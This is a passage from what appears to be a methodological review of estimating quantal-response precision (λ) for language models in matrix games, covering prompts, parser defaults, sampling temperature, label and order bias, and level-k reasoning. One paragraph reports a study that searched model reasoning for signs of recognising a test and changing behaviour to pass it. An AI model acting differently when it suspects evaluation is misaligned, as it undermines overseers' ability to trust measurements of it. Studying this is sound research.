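The actions have neutral names, single letters such as J and F. By contrast, the prisoner's dilemma prompt in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* named the game, called the actions Cooperate and Defect, and stated that both players defect in Nash equilibrium. A model that defects after reading this may be following the text and ignoring the payoffs, a confound that the paper acknowledges. Some models still favour certain letters or the option listed first, so Foster rotated the letters and the order of the options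 across 12 versions of each prompt.

The two prompts also differ in whether they give the model a goal. Foster lists the earnings without telling the model to maximise them, while the other prompt tells it to maximise its own total payoff. Either is defensible, but the choice affects what λ measures. When the prompt includes the instruction, λ describes how well the model pursues a goal that someone gave it. Otherwise, λ also reflects the model's default preferences, which may include fairness to the other player.

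The prompt should also specify how the opponent plays in at least part of the battery, for instance that a computer will choose Left with probability 0.25. In the k = 8 version of asymmetric matching pennies with u = 1, Top's expected payoff is then 1 point higher than Bottom's. Changing the stated probability to 0.5 raises Top's advantage to 3 points, and at 0.05 Bottom is better by 0.6. One payoff table can therefore supply gaps of any size up to 7 points, and we don't have to guess what the model believes about its opponent. The drawback is that the model no longer has to predict anyone. A battery made up only of such games would measure how well a model responds to known odds, which is just part of playing against people or other models.

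Reasoning models need a high token limit to finish their answers. Foster first allowed 16,384 tokens per reply, but in an initial test with Qwen3.8 27B this limit cut off 285 of 3,024 replies. Nearly all of these were at k = 4 and k = 8, where about one reply in seven was cut off. Dropping them would have biased the sample towards short deliberations in the games with lopsided payoffs. After Foster doubled the limit, it cut off only 7 of 8,648 replies. Foster kept a model's setting only if at least 95% of its replies were valid, and replaced the remaining invalid ones with new draws. This rule seems sensible, although replacement still slightly favours reasoning that finishes within the limit.

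A researcher should count unreadable replies separately from bad choices. Cobben and colleagues score them as incorrect, which is tolerable for a benchmark of good outcomes but would lower a fitted λ. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that their baseline model, Qwen3-32B, gave valid output only 8% of the time and solved about 1% of the games. They decline to interpret that solve rate as a measure of the model's reasoning.

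### Games the model already knows

A model may recall the solution to a published game instead of working it out. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that models retrieve the answers to textbook games from their training data, and predicts that models will make systematic errors of their own in games with unfamiliar solutions. If that is right, a λ fitted to textbook games partly measures recall and will be too high for new games.

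Some of Foster's data show directly that Gemini 3.8 Flash recognized the game. At a base prize of 100 dollars, it named Goeree or Holt in 13% of its replies, and in 42% when it played Row at k = 4. Goeree and Holt never ran a version with k = 4, so changing the payoffs had not disguised the game. The true rate may be higher, because Google returns only a summary of the model's reasoning. The other five models almost never named the economists.

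It is unclear whether this changed Gemini's choices. At k = 4 it chose Top 64% of the time, compared with at least 97% for every other model. But at k = 8 it chose Top 99% of the time, like the others, although it named the economists in 27% of those replies. Of the ten Gemini Row replies that Foster read in full, two named the original paper. One chose Top and the other chose Bottom.

Nie and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-9B did well on named textbook games, but came close to equilibrium in only 34% of newly generated two-by-two games, 18% of three-by-three games and 2% of five-by-five games, even when they counted the best of four attempts. Showing it three solved examples cut the two-by-two figure to 10%. The model is small, and writing out equilibrium probabilities for both players is harder than picking an action, so we can infer little from these percentages about the λ of a leading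 model. They do suggest that a model's success on famous games is poor evidence that it will succeed on new ones.

Recognition doesn't explain all good play, though. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe by rewriting its rules. In one disguised version, a Gemini 3.1 model named the game in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries and still played almost perfectly. It may have recognised the game more often than that, since a model can recognise a game without naming it.

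*CHBench* (2025), whose battery has 4 classic and 11 randomly generated games, argues instead that classic games cause no leakage from training data, because each is a whole class of games rather than one particular table. Gemini's replies at k = 4 are evidence against this, since they connected an unpublished table with the published class. Developers may also train on such games deliberately. *GIFT* (2026) trains models on classic matrix games and randomly transforms the payoffs while preserving the strategic structure, so even a rescaled prisoner's dilemma may be familiar. The safest course is to fit λ on newly generated games, search the replies for names of known ones, and keep the classic games as a separate group for comparison.

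### Payoffs that nobody pays

Economists usually pay subjects according to the payoff table, so that the table describes something the subjects want. In Foster's game, the dollar amounts are part of the text and no money changes hands, so a temperature of 10 dollars means 10 dollars as written in the prompt.

This matters most for claims about stakes. Foster cites a lottery-choice experiment by Holt and Laury (2002) in which scaling up real payoffs made people more averse to risk, but scaling up hypothetical ones did not. If people react differently to imaginary money, then a model making the same choices after a zero is added to the payoffs in its prompt is weak evidence of how an agent would behave with a real budget. A fair comparison with humans would also use people who answered hypothetical questions.

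A model might also behave differently if it suspects a test. Cobben and colleagues used another model to search the reasoning of ten models for signs that they recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. They found such signs in 0.34% of samples on average, and in at most 2% for any model. But their scenarios imitate real decisions, while Foster tells the model at the start of the prompt that it is taking part in a study, so the low rate may not hold for bare payoff tables. The only direct remedy is to compare λ with choices in a task that has real consequences.

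### When the parser answered for the model

In March 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun released the first version of *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they estimated a λ of 1.10 (interval 1.00 to 1.20) for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, and about 0.01 for each of the other six models. They suggested that Kimi K2's explicit step-by-step reasoning might explain the difference.

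In fact, Kimi K2 had failed to answer most of the time. The experiment limited every reply to 1,024 tokens, including hidden reasoning. Reasoning models often reached the limit before deciding and returned empty text. The parser, the program that extracts an action from the reply, then filled in a fixed action without raising an error.

| Game | Action recorded for an empty reply | What it looks like | Kimi K2's unusable replies |
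|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Strict pursuit of the higher payoff | 78% |
| Bluffing game | Claim the lowest number | A player who never bluffs | 99.5% |
| Auction | Bid half the item's value | Perfect equilibrium play | 89% |

GPT-5-mini had the same problem in the bluffing game, where 86% of its recorded moves were defaults.

The default could produce a λ near 1.10. Defecting gains 1 or 2 points in a round of this prisoner's dilemma, depending on what the other player does. At λ = 1.10, the logit rule predicts defection 75% of the time for a gap of 1 and 90% for a gap of 2. The parser alone supplied defections in 78% of Kimi K2's moves, which is within that range. Because the six opponents mostly cooperated, constant defection also won games, which put Kimi K2 far ahead in the ratings. The narrow interval did not reveal the problem, since a fixed default produces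 very consistent data.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found the error by checking each recorded move against the raw reply. They withdrew the λ of 1.10 and published the share of valid moves for every model and game. An audit like this takes little work, and other studies with tight token limits probably have similar errors that nobody has looked for.

### The same payoffs in different words

If λ describes how a model responds to payoffs, it shouldn't change much when only the wording of the game changes. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) call two descriptions of a game payoff-equivalent when they present the same actions and payoffs, apart from a known change of labels. They propose fitting λ separately under each description and comparing the values, but they have not yet done so. The choice data they reanalyse come from models as old as GPT-3.5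 and GPT-4.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested the effect of rewording the prompt in their bluffing game. Each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, announces a number, and decides which of the other player's announcements to challenge. The bluff rate is how often players with a secret number of 3 or less announce a higher one. Two models played against copies of themselves under the original prompt, a formal description and a minimal one, with ten games for each combination of model and prompt.

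GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate rose from 0.08 under the original prompt to between 0.65 and 0.67 under the other two, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 0.59 under all three. The equilibrium rate is two thirds, so GPT-4o-mini appears to bluff far too rarely under the original prompt but at almost exactly the right rate under the minimal one. Ten games give about 100 relevant choices, so chance cannot plausibly explain a jump this large. The prompts differed in several ways at once, however, so it is unclear from this test which change mattered.

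The first release had instead reported that rewording eliminated Haiku's bluffing. Records from the reworded games lacked a field that the analysis code needed, so the code found no observations and reported a bluff rate of zero.

Presenting a game as a story can change models' choices even more than rewording it. When Cobben and colleagues presented prisoner's dilemmas as bare payoffs, models defected about 91% of the time. In realistic scenarios, they cooperated 47% of the time on average, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. These scenarios involve matters such as autonomous weapons, which change what is at stake, so they are not strictly payoff-equivalent to the bare versions. The results still suggest that a λ estimated from abstract tables may not apply to a realistic task.

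Not every model is so sensitive. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) rewrote a public goods game, in which players contribute tokens to a shared pool, as a community project. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters contributed 93.5% of its tokens under the original wording and 94% under the new one. This is weak evidence of stability because contributions were already near the maximum and the new wording was tested in only one run.

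### Checks for a published estimate

A reader can have some confidence in a published λ if the study meets these conditions:

- It prints the full prompts, payoff tables and token limits.
- It gives the share of valid replies for each model and game, and never replaces a missing reply with an action.
- The analysis stops with an error when someone feeds it empty replies.
- Most of the payoff tables are new, and the authors searched the replies for the names of known games.
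- The model makes some mistakes in the games that determine λ.
- Some prompts state the opponent's probabilities, and the study names the belief it assumes in all the others.
- It reports λ separately for at least two payoff-equivalent wordings and two payoff scales.

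## Where the randomness in a model's answers comes from

A researcher who fits λ treats every departure from the better action as noise in how the player responds to payoffs. There is little alternative when the players are people, because researchers can't observe how a person made a choice, but they can see and control some of the causes in a language model. Software draws each token at random, the model may reason its way to different conclusions on different attempts, and the order of the options and the letters that label them can affect its choice. All of these can change λ even when the model's response to payoffs stays the same.

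### The sampler

When a model answers with a single token, such as the letter J or F, it first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. (Engineers call these scores logits.) The sampler, the software that picks the token, divides each score by the sampling temperature T and turns the results into probabilities. If we ignore all other tokens and write s(J) and s(F) for the two scores, the probability of J is:

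P(J) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(J) − s(F))/T))

This has the same form as the logit response, with scores in place of expected payoffs and 1/T in place of λ. Connecting it to payoffs takes an assumption about the scores. The simplest is that the score gap grows in proportion to the payoff gap Δ, plus a fixed bias b towards one label:

s(J) − s(F) = c·Δ + b

The log odds of J are then (c/T)·Δ + b/T. The fitted precision is the slope on Δ, so λ = c/T. Lowering T from 1 to 0.25 quadruples λ, although the model's weights and scores do not change. For example, with c = 0.5 per point and no bias, a model takes the better of two actions 2 points apart 73% of the time at T = 1 and 98% of the time at T = 0.25. Its rationality temperature, T/c, falls from 2 points to half a point.

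The sampler's part of this derivation is exact. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that drawing a token this way is equivalent to the random-disturbance version of the logit rule, with T setting the size of the disturbances. Economists have to assume such disturbances in people, but in a language model they follow from how the software works.

Some samplers also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. A common method, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a set total. If that total is 95% and the better action has a probability of 96%, the sampler removes the worse action. This happens whenever the gap between the two actions is above about three rationality temperatures, so the model never makes a mistake at those gaps and its choices no longer follow the logit rule.

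Researchers can test the assumption about the scores on open-weight models, because the published weights let them read the scores directly. Buchanan and Foster did this for seven such models, asking each to choose between two investment portfolios by answering A or B. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation. They defined its value as the expected return minus a penalty for risk, which they estimated for each model. The slope c ranged from 0.039 per percentage point of return for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B. At T = 1, these slopes correspond to rationality temperatures of 26 and 0.7 percentage points. Llama would have the same λ as Gemma at T = 1 if its sampling temperature were about 0.026.

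Estimating λ from a model's scores instead of its choices avoids two problems. The estimate has no sampling error, and it is finite even for a model that never errs. When one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, the average score gap was 6.1, which at T = 1 means about one mistake in 450 answers, and few experiments repeat a question often enough to observe one.

The straight line explained 89% to 98% of the variation in score gaps on pairs that Buchanan and Foster had selected to make the estimates precise. On randomly drawn pairs, it explained only 48% to 71%, and c was higher for every model, by 7% to 47%. So c depends on which questions the researcher asks, even without sampling noise. The scores may level off at large payoff gaps, which would make the slope look smaller in a set with many extreme pairs.

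### The sampling temperature in a game

Foster varied T in asymmetric matching pennies. Three of the six models have published weights (Qwen3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), so Foster could run them locally, set T and turn reasoning off. The other three (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) are commercial, and Foster ran them only with reasoning.

Every model played both roles at k = 2, 4 and 8, with base prizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 dollars, which makes 18 situations. Each situation had 12 prompt versions, which combined three pairs of letters, two ways of assigning each pair to the actions, and two listing orders. The open-weight models gave 40 valid replies per version and the commercial ones gave 10. The size of the prize made little difference. Pooling the prizes gives 1,440 and 360 replies, respectively, for each role and value of k.

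The table shows the results when the open-weight models answered immediately with one letter. The less common action is the one the model chose less often under a given prompt version, whether or not it was the worse one. A version counts as pure if the model chose the same action in at least 95% of its replies.

| Model | Range of T | Share of less common action | Pure versions out of 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
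| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.25 to 1.25 | 9.3% to 31.4% | 122 to 2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.25 to 1 | 18.4% to 36.1% | 75 to 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.25 to 1.5 | 1.5% to 6.9% | 201 to 152 |

Qwen3.8 looks like a fairly decisive player at T = 0.25 and an erratic one at T = 1.25. Gemma 4 stayed decisive throughout, presumably because the gaps between its scores are larger.

However, the formula λ = c/T does not predict the pooled results well. At k = 8, Qwen3.8 chose Top in 65.1% of replies at T = 1.25 and 76.7% at T = 0.25. If its beliefs about Column are the same at both settings, λ is proportional to the logarithm of the odds of choosing Top. The shares then imply that λ rose by a factor of 1.9, while the formula predicts a factor of 5. The most likely reason for the gap is the bias b, which differs between prompt versions and which pooling hides.

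### Letters and listing order

Suppose c = 1, T = 1 and Top is worth 1 point more than Bottom, but the model adds 3 to the score of whichever action comes first in the prompt. When Top comes first, the score gap is 4 and the model chooses Top 98% of the time. When Top comes second, the gap is −2 and the model chooses Top 12% of the time. A researcher who balances the two orders and pools the answers gets 55% Top, which gives λ = 0.2 instead of the true slope of 1. At T = 0.25, the two rates are almost exactly 100% and 0%, so the pooled share is 50% and λ is close to zero. Lowering the sampling temperature therefore makes the model look less rational in this example, although the formula implies the opposite.

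Gemma 4's immediate answers come close to this extreme. As Row at k = 4 with a base prize of 100 dollars, it chose Top in every reply when Top was listed first and in none when Top was listed second. Pooled over both orders, Top's share was 50%, the same as for a coin toss, although the answer to each prompt was completely predictable. At k = 8, it chose Top in 92% of replies. If Gemma 4 expected Column to play both actions equally often, the listing order outweighed an expected gain of 100 dollars at k = 4 but usually not one of 300 dollars at k = 8.

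The letters used as labels also affect the choice. Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when its label was J than when it was F, and Nemotron chose an action 48 points more often when its label was Z than when it was W. For each combination of model, role, base prize and k (4 or 8), Foster tested whether the 12 versions could share one choice probability. For the immediate answers, the test rejected a single probability in 35 of 36 cases.

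Presentation matters most when the payoff gap is small, as the formula c·Δ + b implies. Buchanan and Foster gave their open-weight models each pair of portfolios twice, with the labels swapped, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio had both higher return and lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs when higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios had equal value according to the model's fitted preferences. Listing order therefore has the most influence at the small payoff gaps that a game battery needs.

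Balancing the order prevents a systematic tilt towards one action but does not remove the distortion in λ. A researcher with access to the model's scores can cancel the bias by comparing the original and swapped prompts. The gap between the scores of A and B is c·Δ + b with the original labels and −c·Δ + b with the labels swapped, so half the difference between the two gaps is c·Δ. Without the scores, a researcher can include the bias as an extra term when fitting λ. But if the choices are as extreme as Gemma 4's at k = 4, neither the extra term nor λ has a finite estimate, and measuring how strongly payoffs affect the choices requires the scores or games with other payoff gaps.

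### Reasoning before the answer

Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and the sampler draws every token of it. Write r for one possible reasoning text. The probability of Top is then a sum over all the texts the model might write:

P(Top) = Σ P(r) · P(Top given r)

By the time the model writes its final letter, the reasoning text r usually supports one action, so P(Top given r) is close to 0 or 1. P(Top) is therefore roughly the share of reasoning texts that lead to Top. The sampling temperature T affects this share through the hundreds or thousands of draws before the final letter, and no simple formula connects T to λ. Lowering T makes the most typical line of argument more common, but that argument may lead to the worse action.

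In Foster's game, reasoning made many choices nearly deterministic at T = 1. Gemma 4 played Row on 72 different prompts at k = 4 and k = 8, and for 65 of them it chose Top in all 40 replies. Where choices still varied, the reasoning differed. Foster read 20 of Haiku's replies as Column, ten that chose Left and ten that chose Right. Haiku worked out the equilibrium probabilities in all 20. It then took the action with the larger probability in the replies that chose Right, and the action with the higher joint earnings in those that chose Left. A fit of λ would count this difference in reasoning as noise in following Column's payoffs.

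Reasoning removed most of the effect of letters. Nemotron's preference for Z over W shrank from 48 points to 5. But the share of its game replies that chose the first-listed action rose from 50% to 82%. The effect of order was strongest at k = 2, where the game is symmetric and neither action has an obvious advantage. Gemma 4, reasoning as Row, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Qwen3.8 did so in 1,432 and Nemotron in 1,438, and each commercial model did so in at least 348 of 360. The pooled share of Top was close to 50% for all six models, as both Nash equilibrium and QRE predict, but only because Foster had listed each action first equally often, not because any model was mixing.

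Buchanan and Foster also asked four small open-weight models to reason before choosing a portfolio. The estimated slope c rose for all four, by 4% for Gemma 2 9B and nearly fivefold for Llama 3.1 8B. The position bias also grew in all four. Turning reasoning on can therefore change λ by more than most differences between models that a researcher would want to detect.

Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, fitted λ to one model, GPT-4o-mini, at three sampling temperatures. The task was to work out which of two boxes had been selected, rather than to play a game. The prompt described the boxes' different mixtures of red and blue balls, the chance that each box had been selected, and the colour of one ball drawn from the selected box. The model had to show its calculations briefly before answering. The study repeated each of 400 scenarios 20 times at each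 temperature, and the analysis assumed a payoff of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

The fitted λ was infinite at T = 0, 13.25 at T = 0.5 and 8.93 at T = 1. Huang and colleagues argue that λ corresponds to 1/T if the model's scores are proportional to expected payoffs. In that case, halving T from 1 to 0.5 should have doubled λ, but λ rose by a factor of only 1.5. Exact doubling was not expected, though, because the model reasoned before answering. A table in the paper's appendix lists 26.49 and 17.86, twice the values in the text, probably because the regression slope in their formula equals 2λ. On the scale used in the text, the standard errors are about 5.1 at T = 0.5 and 2.7 at T = 1, so the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish doubling from no change.

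Setting T to zero does not guarantee identical answers. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that AI agents' success rates on tasks still varied between runs at T = 0. For one combination of model and software, the variance was higher at T = 0 (1.2%) than at T = 0.6 (0.7%). *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of how stable models' reasoning is, found the same run-to-run variance at T = 0, 0.35 and 0.7. It lists possible causes that it did not test, such as providers processing many users' requests together. In a long reasoning text, a tiny numerical difference can change one early token and then everything after it.

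*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, compared T = 0 with the developers' recommended settings and found no significant difference in results for any of its 11 models. This is weak evidence that T can be ignored when fitting λ. A benchmark score averages over many questions, so random changes in individual answers can cancel out, whereas λ measures the randomness itself.

### Stated probabilities and a random-number tool

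In many of the replies that Foster read, the model computed an equilibrium mix and then chose a single action, so perhaps the models could not randomise according to the mix they had computed. Foster tested this with a task that had no opponent and no prizes. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise, using nine probabilities from 1% to 99%.

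With reasoning on, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies in which the two probabilities were unequal. Following the stated probabilities exactly would have produced the less likely letter about 666 times. Haiku and Gemini also never chose the less likely letter, while Luna chose it in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. Immediate answers were no more reliable. Gemma 4 chose the more likely letter at every sampling temperature that Foster kept, and Nemotron chose the letter named in the prompt 56% of the time when that letter's stated probability was 1%. Qwen3.8 came closer to the stated probabilities as T rose from 0.25 to 1, but its average error was still 9 percentage points.

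If a model's strategy is to play an action two thirds of the time, it will usually play that action every time. The strategy therefore can't be inferred from the model's choice frequencies, and a λ fitted to them reflects both how the model evaluates the game and its inability to randomise.

Foster then gave the models an optional tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In the stated-probability task they nearly always used it, and the average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about the error that chance alone would produce. In the game, the models differed in how often they used it. The table shows Row's choices at k = 8, where the equilibrium share of Top is 50%.

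| Model | Top without the tool | Top with the tool available | Decisions that used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 98% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 73.7% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 99.0% | 1% |

Haiku's play moved much closer to equilibrium. But its fitted λ falls to about a fifteenth of its earlier value if a researcher assumes that Row expects even odds from Column, because Haiku now takes the action that looks better under that assumption much less often. The weights were the same in both conditions. The prompt with the tool also contained a paragraph about randomness, which may have had some effect by itself.

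### Making λ comparable between models

For one-token answers from open-weight models, researchers should run every model at T = 1 with top-p and similar cut-offs disabled, or report λ·T, which equals c when the score assumption holds. Better still, they can read the scores directly instead of sampling answers. They should also show each question with the labels and the order swapped, estimate the bias along with λ, and publish the choice shares for each version, since a pooled 50% can come from a model that chooses at random or from one that always picks the first option.

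Multiplying λ by T has no justification for a model that reasons, so the fitted λ applies only to the configuration that produced it, including the sampling temperature, the amount of reasoning, the token limit and any tools. These are hard to equalise across models, even in careful studies. In Foster's experiment, Qwen3.8 ran at "xhigh" reasoning effort, the default in its prompt template, while GPT-6 Luna ran at medium. A researcher can at least refit λ at two or three values of T and see whether the ranking of the models changes.

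Part of a closed model's configuration is hidden. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran at its default sampling temperature because its interface did not accept a temperature setting, and none of the three commercial providers discloses all its sampler settings. Buchanan and Foster show that choices alone cannot separate c from T when T is unknown. If one closed model has twice the λ of another on one-token answers, it may respond twice as strongly to payoffs, or its provider may use half the sampling temperature. A provider could change λ overnight by changing a default.

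The combined figure is still useful to someone who will use the model exactly as the provider serves it, because the same hidden sampler will affect the model's choices there too. λ then describes the product as served on a particular date, so the researcher should report the exact model version, the date and every setting the interface exposes, and repeat some of the games later to check for changes.

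## What else the parameter absorbs: preferences, beliefs and depth of reasoning

To fit λ, a researcher has to assume what each outcome is worth to the player and what the player expects its opponent to do. A mistake in either assumption distorts the estimate, and can make a player who follows its aims very consistently seem to choose at random.

### A model that nearly always cooperates

In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 99.5% of rounds. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. Suppose a model cooperates just as often when it plays this game only once.

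If we assume the model values only its own payoff, it takes the worse action 99.5% of the time, whatever it expects the other player to do, so the estimate of λ is zero, the value for random play.

Now suppose the model counts each point the other player earns as a point of its own, and expects the other player to cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting 5 + 0 = 5, so cooperating is better by 1 point. The log odds of cooperating 99.5% of the time are ln(0.995/0.005) = 5.3, so λ is 5.3. The temperature is about a fifth of a point, which makes the model a very precise player.

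More generally, let α be the value the model places on a point for the other player, and q the probability it gives to the other player cooperating. The gap in favour of cooperating is:

Cooperate minus Defect = α·(4 − q) − (1 + q)

Dividing 5.3 by this gap gives λ whenever the gap is positive. If the gap is negative, the estimate is zero.

| Value of a point for the other player (α) | λ if the model expects cooperation | λ at even odds | λ if it expects defection |
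|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 21 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The same 99.5% gives estimates of λ from 0 to 21. The largest comes from the smallest positive gap, because a player needs a very high λ to choose so consistently when little is at stake. For a model that expects cooperation, the estimate is zero if α is below two thirds and grows without limit as α falls toward two thirds from above.

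One cooperation rate can't determine both α and λ, but changing the payoffs can help. Suppose the prompt states that the other player will cooperate, and the researcher raises the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 6. For a model with α = 1 and λ = 5.3, the two actions are now equally good, so cooperation should fall to 50%. For a model with a lower λ and a higher α, cooperation would also fall, but by less. If the rate doesn't change, the model may have a habit of choosing the cooperative action, and the researcher should fit that habit as a constant, like the bias towards a letter or a list position.

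Even a selfish player may cooperate in a repeated game, hoping the other player will keep cooperating. Pechon-Elkins and Chun did not tell the models how many rounds there would be, and their payoff formula gave future cooperation a fixed weight of 0.1. With a large enough weight, cooperating would have been the better action and λ would have been positive.

Concern for the other player also makes λ depend on the type of game. If α is constant, the log odds of choosing one action over another are:

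log odds = λ·(own payoff gap + α × other player's payoff gap)

In a constant-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the other player's gap is the negative of the first player's. A researcher who considers only the model's own payoffs will then estimate λ·(1 − α). In a game where both players always earn the same, the estimate will be λ·(1 + α). For a model with λ = 1 and α = 0.5, the two estimates are 0.5 and 1.5. The researcher could conclude that the model is three times as precise in equal-payoff games as in constant-sum games, even though its precision and preferences are the same in both.

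### Models of limited reasoning

Level-k reasoning is a simple theory of what players expect from each other. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent, and researchers usually assume it picks each action equally often. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. A player who expects the opponent to pick each action equally often, as in many of the examples so far, is therefore a level-1 player.

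In asymmetric matching pennies with k above 2, the levels choose as follows:

| Level | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | either, at random | either, at random |
| 1 | Top | either (both earn the same) |
| 2 | Top | Right |
| 3 | Bottom | Right |
| 4 | Bottom | Left |

The cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong introduced in 2004, changes what players believe about their opponents. Each player thinks that all the others are at lower levels than its own, so a level-2 player expects a mixture of level-0 and level-1 opponents. The shares of the levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ (tau). According to *General Social Agents* (2025), Camerer and colleagues found that τ = 1.5 often predicts human choices well. At that value, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3.

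*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) applies both theories to a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level 0 guesses 50 on average, so level 1 guesses two thirds of that, about 33. In the level-k model, level 2 guesses about 22. In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of opponents to be level 0 and 60% to be level 1, so it expects an average of 40 and guesses about 27.

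Neither theory allows for mistakes above level 0. Quantal level-k adds them by replacing the best response with a logit response, so that a player has both a level and a precision λ. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023) define the corresponding quantal cognitive hierarchy in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*. In that model, every player above level 0 has the same λ and gives a logit response to the mixture of lower levels.

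Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, fitted a related model, truncated QRE, to 22 language models. It ties precision to depth:

λ_k = γ·k

share of players at level k = τ^k·exp(−τ)/k!

P(a) = Σ (share at level k) × (probability that level k chooses a)

A level-0 player has a precision of zero and so chooses at random, and each higher level adds γ (gamma) to the precision. Jia and colleagues report τ as the measure of reasoning depth and treat γ as an adjustment for the game's context.

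Their printed formula for beliefs looks wrong because it multiplies the probabilities that the lower levels give to an action, where the usual model takes a weighted average. If level 0 plays Left with probability 0.5 and level 1 with probability 0.9, the products are 0.45 for Left and 0.05 for Right, which add up to 0.5 instead of 1. Expected payoffs calculated this way are too small, and the error grows with the level. The formula may be a misprint, but if the software also used it, the error distorted the estimates.

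A more basic problem with fitting τ and γ separately to each game, as Jia and colleagues did with 30 runs per game, is that different pairs of values can fit the same choices. Suppose a model defects 85% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma where defecting gains 2 points whatever the other player does. With correctly averaged beliefs, τ = 1.2 fits this rate if γ is infinite, because the 30% of players at level 0 defect half the time and everyone else always defects. But τ = 4 with γ = 0.26 also gives 85%, so we can't tell from this game whether the model's average depth is 1.2 or 4.

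### Telling depth from precision

A shallow but precise reasoner can make the same choices as a deep but noisy one. In the stag hunt described earlier, Hare always earns 3 points, and Stag earns 4 if the other player also chooses it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model chooses Hare 88% of the time. If the model is a level-1 player, it expects its opponent to choose each option half the time, so Hare's expected payoff is 1 point higher than Stag's and the choices give λ = 2. If it is a level-2 player, it expects its opponent to choose mostly Hare, so the difference is about 2 points and the same choices give a λ of about 1.

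The opposite problem arises when a model reasons to different depths on different attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash may be an example. It chose Top 64% of the time at k = 4 in Foster's game, far less often than the other five models. If we assume all six expected even odds, and use the base prize as the unit, λ is about 0.6 for Gemini and roughly 3.5 or more for the others, which makes Gemini look by far the noisiest.

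But Gemini may have been reasoning more deeply. Foster read ten of the replies it gave as Row at k = 4 and k = 8. In two of them, Gemini used level-3 reasoning to choose Bottom. It predicted that Column would foresee Row's attraction to the large prize and play Right, which makes Bottom the better choice. If Gemini reached its other Bottom choices at k = 4 the same way, its low λ largely reflects deeper reasoning in about a third of its replies. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that a model has to reproduce the mix of reasoning levels among people, and not just noisy responses, to match the spread of human choices.

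If the fitted model leaves out λ, its estimate of reasoning depth absorbs the player's errors instead. *CHBench* fits hierarchies with levels 0 to 3 in which every player above level 0 gives an exact best response. Such a model has to attribute any action that is not a best response at any of those levels to level 0, so a player who reasons deeply but is slightly careless will look partly non-strategic.

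To separate depth of reasoning from precision, a researcher needs games in which each level chooses a different action. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, describe a game that doesn't meet this requirement. Two players divide a pool of items, and each claims a bundle. If a level-0 player claims some bundle, a level-1 player should claim everything else, and a level-2 player should claim the same bundle as the level-0 player, so the researcher can't tell levels 0 and 2 apart from their claims.

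One of their alternatives is a modified money-request game. Each player asks for a number of points from 50 to 70 and receives it. A player earns a bonus of 24 points for asking for exactly 2 less than the other player, or 8 points for asking for exactly 1 less. A level-0 player asks for the maximum of 70, a level-1 player asks for 68, a level-2 player asks for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. A player's most common request shows its depth of reasoning, and how often it asks for something else shows its precision.

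In one of two conditions, Zhang and Sarkar told four models how deeply their opponent reasoned. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro then made exactly the right request in 88% to 91% of trials of the money-request game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 49%, but came within one level in 99%. Its individual best responses were correct, but at deeper levels it usually stopped one step too soon.

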